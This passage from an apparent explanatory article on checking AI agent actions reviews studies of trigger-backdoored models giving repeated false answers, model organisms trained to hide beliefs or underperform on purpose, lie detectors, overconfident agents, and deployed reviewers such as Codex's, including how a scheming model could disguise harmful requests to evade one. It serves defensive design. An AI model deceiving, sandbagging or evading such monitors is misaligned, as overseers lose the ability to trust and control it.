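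The sixth, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, showed no such difference. It answered 97% of questions correctly without the trigger and 6% with it. Its average belief was 0.87 for false answers and 0.89 for correct ones, and its token probabilities were almost equal too. Belief, commitment and token probability all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. Since 94% of its answers with the trigger were false, ten samples of one prompt would all give the false answer at least 54% of the time on average. Requiring all ten samples to agree would therefore stop fewer than half of these errors.

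These answers may not be lies. The models usually reasoned as if the false answer were correct, and the labelling model marked only 11% to 25% of the false answers as deceptive. If the shop's agent has learned to treat a 20-day-old purchase as too old whenever a customer writes informally, it may sincerely say yes when asked whether it believes its answer.

### Lie detectors on trained lies

Cooney and colleagues had the same problem finding models to test lie detectors on. A detector can find a lie only if the model believes something other than what it says, but in seven existing families of model organisms they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. So they built their own. They wrote instructions for seven kinds of hidden behaviour, recorded a model following them, and trained it on edited versions of those recordings with the instructions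 removed. They made 13 model organisms this way from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters.

One organism believed that the user was a woman but denied having any information about the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English. Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, and tested whether the belief affected new tasks. For example, the first organism used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% to 78% of new tasks, depending on the base model, and the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming in 94%.

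The researchers also prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The table compares prompted and trained lies for three detectors, using medians for the two base models and the organisms built from them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

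| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier probe | internal activity during the answer | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| New probe | internal activity as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Log-probability classifier | "yes" and "no" probabilities on 50 follow-up questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

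After a suspected lie, the model is asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the log-probability classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the two replies. It doesn't measure the entropy of an answer or an action, so its good result on prompted lies is no evidence that an entropy gate would catch them, and its failure on trained lies doesn't prove that such a gate would fail.

AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy for all three detectors, which suggests that the cut-off was part of the problem. Cooney and colleagues set each cut-off so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary responses. If the earlier probe still flagged only 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that it caught about 5% of the lies. It could catch more with a different cut-off, but choosing one requires known lies, and a shop would rarely have any from its own agent.

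Training doesn't explain the whole drop either. When Cooney and colleagues only prompted the base models with the gender instructions, the earlier probe and the log-probability classifier were already close to chance, so these two detectors seem to transfer poorly to this kind of lie. The new probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the same prompted lies, so its later fall more likely came from training.

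The fourth detector was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read both the reasoning and the answer. It scored 0.82 on trained lies, by far the best result. But the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave it an advantage. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on models that don't write down their hidden aims. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they might still help as one of several auditing tools.

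These organisms lied in conversation and did not take actions with tools. All 13 were built on two closely related base models and trained on recordings of prompted behaviour. A hidden aim that develops during ordinary training could look different inside the model.

### A possible internal signature

If lying requires a model to represent both the truth and a falsehood, its internal activity might show the conflict even when its answer is certain. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looked for such a signature with a measure called residual rank. A model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, and these lists form a matrix. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of that matrix, which show how much of it lies along each of its main directions, then

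$$\text{residual rank} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}.$$

The value is higher when eight directions leave more of the activity unexplained, which Nyoma interprets as a sign of competing information.

To separate lying from being wrong, Nyoma trained one small GPT-2 model to answer correctly without a trigger and wrongly with it. Another model learned only the wrong answers, so its training included no correct answers that conflicted with them. Residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high in the model that had learned both. However, only that model's prompts contained the trigger. Nyoma notes that residual rank depends on text length, so the trigger itself may account for part of the difference.

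Nyoma then tested newer models that had not been trained to lie. Three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were asked to lie in a role-play, and residual rank was higher for the lie than for the honest answer on every fact tested (18 facts for one model, 40 for another and 34 for the third). Two of them also played a bluffing game in which they made up their own lies. Residual rank was again higher for the lie in every pair, 24 for one model and 11 for the other. Telling the models to make the lie sound natural did not hide it. In a check on 20 facts with the smallest model, the difference remained after Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the prompts that asked for a lie.

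These perfect scores come from comparing an honest answer with a lie about the same fact. A gate has only the agent's proposed action, with no honest version to compare it with. When answers were not compared in pairs, the smallest model also had a higher residual rank when it was simply wrong (0.208) than when it answered honestly (0.176), so a high rank could reflect uncertainty rather than deception. Honest answers and lies also came from different instructions, so the signature may partly reflect that difference.

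All the models were small, each test used at most a few dozen facts, and Nyoma did not test deception that arises from a model's own learned goals. This signature may not carry over to such deception, given the drop that Cooney and colleagues found between prompted and trained lies. Measuring residual rank also requires access to the model's internal activity.

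## Adding stated confidence, internal probes and outside checks

A gate could combine sampling with any other signal, such as the lie detectors in the previous section, which don't rely on disagreement between samples. A second signal is worth adding only if it catches errors that sampling misses. Suppose the shop finds 100 wrong refunds in its records. Sampling would have caught 60 of them, and the other 40 were repeated errors. Two other signals, A and B, would each have caught 50 of the 100.

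| | A catches | A misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling catches | 50 | 10 |
| Sampling misses | 0 | 40 |

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling catches | 20 | 40 |
| Sampling misses | 30 | 10 |

A gate that stops a refund when either sampling or the new signal flags it catches 60 errors with A and 90 with B. A and B look equally good when tested alone, so the shop has to test them on the same cases as sampling. It also has to count how many correct refunds the gate stops. If sampling and the new signal each stop 10% of correct refunds, together they stop between 10% and 20%.

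### Stated confidence alongside samples

Asking the model how sure it is takes the least extra compute of these additions. It uses a few more tokens and works through any provider's interface. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested it with three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple choice. The paper's combined score is the unweighted average of the agreement score and the mean stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer. The table gives AUROCs.

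| Subject | Agreement, eight samples | Stated confidence, eight samples | Both, two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. With two samples, the agreement score can only be 1 or 0.5, so many answers get the same score, and stated confidence helps rank them. The weights made little difference as long as neither signal was ignored. The gain was largest where the two signals were least correlated, which was in mathematics and when there were few samples.

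Even with eight samples, adding stated confidence to agreement raised the AUROC in mathematics from 0.794 to 0.884. Stated confidence therefore probably separates some right answers from wrong ones when all the samples agree. But Del and colleagues measured all errors together, so their results don't show what share of repeated errors it detects.

### Agents that expect to succeed

The results are worse for agents on long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the task, with only the request and the code to read, and again afterwards, with the finished repair. In another version of the later review, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

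| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after the task | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error, after the task | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error, after a bug search | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

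Pre-task estimates ranked outcomes slightly better than post-task estimates, although they were based on less information. With so few successes, the difference for any one model could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. Asking for estimates during the task didn't reliably help either. Claude's confidence fell by an average of 0.46 in runs that succeeded and 0.38 in runs that failed.

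The bug search gave the best calibration but cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. For GPT, the search lowered the estimates about equally for good and bad repairs, so rescaling the ordinary estimates would have worked better and cost less. For Gemini and Claude, the search lowered the estimates more for bad repairs than for good ones, as a gate requires, but neither difference was statistically significant.

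Asking several models would not have solved the problem. Before the task, all three made the same forecast of success or failure for 87% of the repairs, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

Part of the overconfidence may come from preference training, in which a reward model scores the responses that the language model learns from. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to identical responses. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the response was bad. Retraining a reward model to prefer high confidence only on good responses cut the calibration error of a Llama 3 model on school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points, without lowering its accuracy.

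Internal probes don't rely on what a model reports, and they did much better than semantic entropy on common misconceptions. But a shop that reaches its agent through a provider's interface usually can't use them.

### Asking the customer

The agent can't tell from low confidence alone whether to ask the customer or staff. In Matsnev's clarification experiment, the agent gave two ratings at every step, one for how much the request left unspecified and one for its confidence in the next action. If the first rating reached 0.5, the agent had to ask the user. This could expose an error that sampling misses. If the shop's agent always assumes that the customer means the €140 pair, all its samples agree, but it may still give the request a high first rating because the message doesn't name a pair.

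Matsnev removed details from about half the tasks in two benchmarks, for example by changing a request to "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full request. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five models. F1 is high only if the agent asks about most unclear requests and few clear ones. The last row gives the calculated score for an agent that asks every time.

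| Method | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence rating | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One rating, kept in the agent's history | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Separate ratings for request and action | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Always asking | about 0.67 | about 0.67 |

On household tasks, separate ratings improved F1 by 73% over a single rating and by 36% over a single rating kept in the history. But they barely beat asking every time, and on shopping tasks they did worse. The agents classified 49% of shopping requests correctly, which is about chance. F1 doesn't count the annoyance of unnecessary questions, so a good F1 score doesn't make always asking a good policy.

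The best cut-off also depended on the model. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 produced clarifying questions for 48% of unclear requests at a cut-off of 0.5 but only 4% at 0.75, while DeepSeek's model did best at 0.75.

Average success across all five sets of tasks fell from 28.6% with one rating to 27.0% with separate ratings. Matsnev attributes the fall to agents spending their reasoning on whether the request was clear. Chance may explain some of this small average difference, but GPT-5.1's success on simulated websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%.

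### What outside checks can establish

Agreement shows only that the agent would propose the same action again. An outside check compares the action with something the agent didn't produce.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Code gives the right result on the inputs tried | Behaviour on other inputs |
| Database lookup | The proposal matches the shop's records | Errors in the records, and facts that appear only in the conversation |
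| Permission rule | The agent may take this type of action | A permitted action with the wrong details |
| Reversible execution | What the action changes, before the change is final | Harm that nobody notices in time |
| Human approval | A person who may know more than the agent accepts the action | Errors that the person overlooks |

Tests and lookups can catch repeated errors because their result doesn't depend on how often the agent makes the mistake. If the agent always counts the return window from delivery instead of from purchase, a few lines of code that read the purchase date will stop every late refund. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested such gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Before any change to a booking, the gate read the database and checked the proposed change against a written rule, without calling another model. This recovered some of the runs that would otherwise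 have left the database in the wrong state without any error message, and the gain also appeared in a separate set of runs.

The rules take work to write and cover only part of a policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) needed 45 formal rules for the 43 tools in τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks, and included only the parts of each policy that a check on tool calls could enforce. Two of the rules were stricter than the original policy, so they could block permitted actions.

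*TACT-Bench* (2026) compares fixed checks with a language model that also reads the conversation. The fixed checks can miss a violation that is evident only from what the customer said, such as a refund the customer never agreed to. The model can catch it but may make other mistakes, and in this test an action went ahead if the verification failed with an error. Any such comparison must also include valid actions, because a checker that blocked everything would score perfectly on tasks the agent should refuse. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses 24 airline tasks that the agent should refuse and 26 that require it to act.

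A reviewing model also does better when it can search the whole codebase and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that a reviewer with this access caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change. They accepted some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a checker that raises too many.

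Making actions reversible gives the other checks more time. The shop could hold each refund for a day before sending the money, so that a customer who receives the wrong confirmation can object.

### How deployed agents decide when to ask

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a fixed order of checks for the agent's automatic mode:

1. Rules set by the user or organisation allow an action, block it or require a person's approval.
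2. Actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder, go ahead.
3. A second model, the classifier, judges nearly everything else. By default it blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to live systems.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software usually goes back to asking the user.

When Claude Code sends an action to the classifier, it leaves out the results of earlier tool calls so that hostile text on a web page can't influence the decision directly. A refund classifier built this way would not receive the €60 price listed in the order for the damaged pair, so the shop would still need a lookup.

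OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. To act outside the sandbox, it needs approval from a person or a separate reviewing agent. According to OpenAI, the reviewer replaces the person but gives Codex no new permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

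In tests with invented cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee and should not count as protection against a scheming model. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

For actions in connected apps, OpenAI lets ChatGPT users approve a single action or all future low-risk actions, and in some cases every supported action. Its ChatGPT agent also asks for confirmation before high-impact actions and requires supervision on certain websites, according to OpenAI's help pages. These published procedures depend mainly on what the action does and what it can affect, and none includes an entropy or agreement score.

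### What human approval adds

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) directly compares human approval with the classifier. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests, and the classifier judged the same commands.

| | Tester blocks | Tester approves |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allows | 6 | 110 |

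The human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89.0%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, so human approval would have added only 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's result. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The experiment also counted only missed dangers, not safe commands the classifier would have blocked, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. People may look more closely when they have a substantial decision to make. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

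### A gate for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 50 are wrong. Five exceed the agent's €300 refund limit. Another 20 conflict with the shop's records, because the return window has closed, the customer has already had a refund or the price doesn't match the payment. In 15, the agent has chosen the wrong pair from an order with several. In the last ten, it misjudges in every sample whether the damage qualifies.

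The gate applies the fixed limit first, then looks up the records. It draws ten samples only for the 300 remaining refunds from orders with several pairs, where disagreement among the samples can reveal doubt about which pair the customer means. Sampling flags 60% of the wrong refunds and 15% of the right ones, as in the earlier example of 1,000 actions. Staff check every flagged case and, for now, are assumed to make no mistakes. All the costs are invented.

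| Stage | Refunds checked | Cost per refund | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 1,000 | almost nothing | almost nothing | stops 5 wrong refunds |
| Lookup | 995 | €0.01 | €10 | stops 20 wrong refunds |
| Ten samples | 300 | €0.20 | €60 | flags 9 wrong and 43 right refunds |
| Staff | 52 | €3 | €156 | stops the 9 and releases the 43 |

The gate catches 34 errors for €226, or about €7 each. Sampling all 1,000 refunds at the same detection rates would catch 30 errors for about €720, including staff time, or €24 each. The estimate for sampling is optimistic because many of the errors that conflict with the records would repeat in every sample.

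The shop could reduce these costs further by having the agent ask the customer before involving staff when the samples disagree only about which pair was damaged. It might also save up to €48 by using two samples and a stated confidence instead of ten samples, but the poor results on software repairs are a reason to test this on past refunds first.

The lookup should also run when the agent closes a case without a refund, because it can flag a refusal that gives the wrong purchase date. A gate that checks only proposed payments would never check the refusals of an agent that turns down valid refunds to protect revenue.

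Of the 923 refunds that pass without a staff check, 16 (1.7%) are wrong. If errors are equally common at every price, the cost rule justifies a €3 check on every refund above about €173, regardless of the samples. This assumes staff catch every mistake. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold would rise to about €1,270, far more than the agent is allowed to refund.
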